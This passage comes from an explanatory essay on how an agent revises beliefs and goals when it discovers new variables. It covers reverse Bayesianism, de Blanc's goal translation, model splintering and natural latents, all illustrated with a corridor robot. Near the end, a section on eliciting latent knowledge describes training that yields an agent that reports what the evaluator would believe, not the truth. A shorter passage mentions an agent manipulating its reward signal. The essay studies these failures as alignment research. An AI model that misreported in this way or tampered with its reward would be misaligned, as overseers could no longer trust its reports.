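For example, suppose the robot blames a delay on a closed door with probability 0.5, a slip with probability 0.3 and a low battery with probability 0.2. It then learns that fire drills also cause delays, and assigns them a probability of 0.1. The old causes share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions as before, so their probabilities become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If the robot later ruled out a fire drill, ordinary updating would return the other three to their original probabilities. The rule gets its name from reversing this update.

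A new variable such as polish splits old possibilities instead of adding to them. In this case the rule keeps the total for each old possibility. The robot's probability of 0.4 for a slip on a fast run becomes a mixture of 0.7 on polished floor and 0.1 on dry floor:

| | Polished | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Clean run | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The rule determines only the last column, so it would also allow the robot to split each total evenly between the two floors, which would make polish irrelevant to slipping. The robot has to get the other numbers from its record or from someone who knows them.

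Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a state specifies the outcome of every available action, so two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five states, for a total of nine. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the original four states in two, for a total of eight. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery does not change how the agent ranks gambles with known odds or bets that differ only on the old possibilities. An agent that meets these conditions and maximises expected utility must keep the old ratios between probabilities.

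They accept that the theory doesn't say how much probability a new possibility should get, and compare this with ordinary Bayesian theory, which doesn't say where an agent's first probabilities should come from.

An agent that expects surprises can reserve some probability for them. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes someone who draws balls from an urn and gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and all unseen colours together 1/4. When a green ball turns up, the person can move 1/16 from the unseen colours to green and leave the probabilities of red and blue unchanged.

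### When the discovery is itself evidence

The main objection is that a new idea can favour some old possibilities over others. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who wonders whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the film's language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

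Suppose she started with even odds that the film was a thriller. She now thinks its language is easy with probability 0.8, and that 70% of films with easy language and 30% of films with difficult language are thrillers. Her probability that it is a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The new variable has only split her old possibilities, but the ratio between their probabilities has changed.

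A defender of the rule can reply that she first became aware of language difficulty and kept her old ratios, and then learned something about the film. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing seems to prompt the second step.

In the corridor example, the robot can use its record of past slips for the second step. Suppose the robot has just slipped when it adds polish to its model. The probability it assigns to a slip on the next fast run rises from 0.4 to 0.58, although nothing has happened in the corridor in the meantime. It rises because the order of past slips, which was irrelevant under the old model, is evidence under the new one. The robot can therefore keep 0.4 as its long-run average and then reinterpret its record, provided it has stored the record and not just the average.

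Another problem is deciding which probability ratios to keep. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani describes a guest who hears someone singing in the shower of a flat. The guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows of, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. If "a tenant" and "Bob" must both remain as likely as "the landlord", all three stay at 0.5, and the probability that the other tenant is singing is zero.

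Mahtani gives two cases with the same structure but opposite answers. In the first, the natural answer is to let the total probability for tenants rise. In the second, someone about to see a fair coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The total probability of tails should stay at 0.5, with some of the lion's probability moving to Stonehenge. The robot's slip rate resembles the coin case, because thousands of runs support the total of 0.4, whatever the floor was like in each run.

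Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first decides which of its old propositions correspond to which new ones, then extends its probabilities. This lets a reformulated version of the rule handle cases like Mahtani's. The model does not specify how the agent should match the propositions, but Roussos suggests that the agent should preserve any earlier reasoning that the discovery does not affect.

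Other versions of the rule allow a discovery to rule out old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theorem in this way. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), the agent first updates on whatever the discovery rules out, and the original rule is the special case where it rules out nothing.

Schipper shows that even a small doubt can break the rule. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in one set of probabilities and 1% confident in a rival set, and always acts on the most probable set. A discovery then splits the favourite into 100 equally likely versions, each with a probability of 0.99%, but leaves the rival as a single version at 1%, so the agent switches to the rival. The result depends on the agent choosing one set instead of averaging them. If the favourite gave an event a probability of 1/2 and the rival gave it 2/3, an agent that averaged would keep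 the event's probability at about 0.502.

People seem to follow the rule in some conditions. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic departures from it when the changed world still contained parts of the old one. When the regime could change completely, participants eventually abandoned their old model. Both responses are sensible. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the old ratios should stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to the possibilities being compared.

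### What the robot gains from a model of polish

Once the robot has polish in its model, it can keep a running probability q that the floor is polished on the next run. As before, a clean fast run earns 1 point, a slip loses 1 and a slow run always earns 0.1. The expected reward for a fast run is

0.8(1 − q) − 0.4q = 0.8 − 1.2q,

which is more than 0.1 when q is below 0.583.

Suppose the robot thinks polish is as likely as not, drives fast and slips. This puts q at 0.8 for the next run. Slow runs tell it nothing about the floor, but the caretaker may have changed the floor's condition in the meantime, so q drifts back towards 0.5:

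| Run after the slip | Probability of polish | Expected reward for a fast run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.74 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

A robot that maximises the reward for the next run therefore drives slowly for six runs and then tries a fast one. But after a long series of clean fast runs, q has fallen to 0.14, and one slip raises it only to 0.53, so the robot keeps driving fast until it slips again.

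This policy earns about 0.255 points per run, up from 0.2 for a robot that always drives fast. But pausing for two runs after every slip, which needs no concept of polish, earns slightly more (0.262). The robot with the better model waits too long because it considers only the next reward and ignores what it would learn about the floor from a fast run. If it drove fast whenever q was below 0.69, it would try again on the fourth run after the slip and earn about 0.28.

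A robot that could see the polish would earn 0.45. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from observing the variable, and adding it to the model helps only modestly. But the robot can use the new model to work out what a sensor would be worth.

### Goals that lose their meaning

The robot's orders need the same attention as its probabilities. When a new variable splits an old state, a goal that refers to the old state still has a meaning, but it may no longer match what the designer wanted. An order to "use the corridor" covers both a polished corridor and a dry one, but whoever gave it may have had only the dry one in mind.

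Sometimes the new model contains nothing corresponding to what the agent's goal referred to. A telescope programmed to photograph the planet Vulcan would have lost its target under Einstein's theory of gravity, although one programmed to photograph Neptune would have been unaffected. De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the agent then has to work out what "temperature" refers to.

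One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the designer cares about the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate.

### De Blanc's method of translation

In 2011 de Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method has three steps:

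1. Find a translation φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one, and a second translation ψ in the other direction.
2. Choose them so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same observations.
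3. Give each new state the expected value, under φ, of the old states it corresponds to.

With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the second step means minimising

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ),

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns of two matrices.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program found this translation:

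| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old right end was worth 1 and every other cell 0, so the new right end is worth 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

The translation gives a less sensible result when the goal concerns the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent wants to stand at a charging socket in old cell 2. The translation assigns a value of 1 to new cell 2 and 0.503 to new cell 3, although no cell contains half a socket. The 0.503 comes only from the near-symmetry of the two corridors.

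The translation also predicts badly there. If the agent is in new cell 3 and moves right, it will reach cell 4. If it translates cell 3 into the old model, makes the same move in that model and translates back, it gets a probability of 0.36 for cell 4 and 0.50 for the right end.

A symmetrical model causes a worse problem. Suppose an agent rides a turntable with four positions that look and behave alike, and its goal is to stop at a particular one. If it adopts a model with more positions, any translation between the old and new models can be rotated by a quarter turn without changing its score, so the method can't determine which position the agent should aim for. De Blanc's program also found several local optima and kept the best result of ten runs. He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

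The old model has one state for the corridor, so φ must map both the polished corridor and the dry one to it, and both inherit the same value. The method therefore gives a definite translation of the goal, but it still ignores the difference that the new variable was meant to capture.

### One order with three meanings

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that worked in one imperfect model break down in the next. A goal splinters when several natural ways of carrying it over to the new model conflict.

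Suppose the robot has an order not to drive fast where the chance of a slip is above one half. Under the old model the chance was always 0.4, so the robot could always drive fast. With polish in the model, the order could mean at least three things:

- **The old verdict stands.** The designers approved fast driving in this corridor, so the robot may drive fast on either floor.
- **The limit applies to each floor.** The slip rate on polish is 0.7, so fast driving is forbidden there. The robot can never be sure that the floor is dry, so strict obedience means it must always drive slowly.
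- **The limit applies to what the robot believes.** Its chance of slipping is 0.1 + 0.6q, which is below one half when q is below 0.667. After a slip seen at even odds, it must drive slowly three times and may drive fast on the fourth run.

These meanings never conflicted before, so the designers had no reason to choose between them, and the robot's record doesn't show which one they would have chosen. The robot could ask them, or it could treat the order as evidence of what they wanted, as in inverse reward design.

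### Finding the old concept in the new model

When an agent's world model changes, it has to work out what its goal's old concepts correspond to in the new model. Researchers call this the ontology identification problem. In a standard example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an agent is told to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers have defined diamond in terms of carbon atoms. If the agent comes to model matter as protons, neutrons and electrons, it has to identify which arrangements of them count as carbon.

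*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simple kind of solution. Let λ̂ describe what happened in the terms of a new model and λ describe it in the terms of an old one. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ for which

Ψ(λ̂) = λ.

For example, if the new model counts fast runs on polish and fast runs on dry floor, adding the two counts gives the old model's number of fast runs. Such a translation always exists when a new variable only splits old features. But the two counts can't be recovered from their total, so an old penalty per fast run doesn't show whether the penalty should differ between the floors.

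In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when a translation must exist. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain them with different hidden variables. In the simplest case, with two observations X₁ and X₂, one agent's hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
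- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose the other agent has a hidden variable M, and X₁ and X₂ are also independent given M. Then Λ must be a function of M. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so if Λ were still uncertain once M was known, X₁ would still give information about X₂.

Suppose a corridor has a permanent floor finish that is either slippery, with a slip rate of 0.7, or not, with a slip rate of 0.1. Let X₁ be the outcomes of ten fast runs and X₂ the outcomes of the next ten. Given the finish, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and either one identifies the finish correctly about 99% of the time. The finish is therefore close to a natural latent, and another agent that explained the same runs would need some variable that nearly determines the finish. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for small errors of this kind.

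Polish that comes and goes meets the conditions much less well. If X₁ is a slip and X₂ is a squeak on the same run, they are independent given whether the floor is polished, but a squeak makes it only 80% likely that the floor is polished. Another agent could predict the same slips and squeaks with a hidden variable that does not reveal whether the floor is polished.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further constraints, these are the most general conditions that guarantee a translation. As a comment on *Natural Latents* explains, a translation must exist from every possible M that makes the observations independent, so a concept that fails the conditions may still translate between two particular agents.

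The theorem applies more easily to a person and a robot who predict equally well than to one robot before and after a discovery. The robot added polish as a variable because the new model predicts better, so its old and new models disagree about the slips. They may still agree about the doors and the lamps, and the theorem could ensure that concepts depending only on those carry over to the new model.

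### When the developers cannot see the variable

Developers can ask the agent what it has found, but they can't be sure its answer is honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an agent to report honestly on variables that its developers can't observe. They define an honest answer as the value that is most probable under the agent's own model.

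Suppose the robot now has a polish sensor and must tell a supervisor whether the floor is polished. The supervisor can't see the floor, so she marks each answer against the caretaker's log. If the log is always right during training, the robot gets the same marks whether it reports the floor's condition or the log entry it expects. The two habits lead to different answers only after training, when the caretaker polishes the floor and forgets to log it.

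Friedl and colleagues proved two results about such cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator, and both can score perfectly in training.

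The results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and the agent is not mistaken about what it observes.
- Each question refers clearly to one variable, in a language that the developers and the agent share.
- Feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, including the agent's answers.
- For the second result, the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally under the training conditions.
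- For the first result, the agent makes a single decision that affects nothing except its reward, and the best decision depends on the state of the environment. Even then, the result holds for almost all environments, not for every one.

The second result doesn't show how often training would produce a dishonest agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings or favour honest agents in some other way. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, to provide feedback.

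The first assumption rules out the problem that a missing variable creates. If the robot has no concept of polish, the supervisor's question refers to nothing in its model, and the definition of an honest answer does not apply. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such mismatches to future work. Adding the variable makes an honest answer possible, but the developers must still find a way to get the robot to give one.

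### How much warning a detected gap gives

The robot can find evidence of a missing variable before it knows what the variable is. About 100 fast runs are usually enough to show that slips come in spells, so the robot could tell its designers that its single slip rate is misleading before it adopts a new model. The designers would then have time to say what they meant by the limit of one half.

However, many missing variables don't change what the goal means. An order to deliver 40 parcels a day means the same thing whether or not the robot's model includes polish, although the best way to carry it out may change. If the robot asked about its goal every time memory improved its predictions, most of its questions could be unnecessary.

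Goals can also lose their meaning without warning from the agent's prediction errors. If polish changed at random on every run, it would leave no pattern in the slips, but the order would be just as ambiguous once someone mentioned polish. A variable that matters only to people, such as the distance between a robot arm and someone's body, may never cause a failed prediction. And an agent can switch between two models that make identical predictions. If it replaced lamp brightness and door angle with the earlier mixtures of the two, its errors would not rise, but an order about the door would no longer refer to any single variable in its model.

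The robot can check more directly by comparing the old and new models before it switches. It can list the old states that the new variable splits and see whether its order could apply differently to the parts. Polish splits a slip rate of 0.4 into 0.7 and 0.1, which lie on opposite sides of the limit, so the robot should ask. If a variable split the same rate into 0.41 and 0.39, both parts would be within the limit and the robot could continue. The check works only if the robot can list the states of both models, which is difficult when it has learned them from camera images and no single variable stands for the floor.
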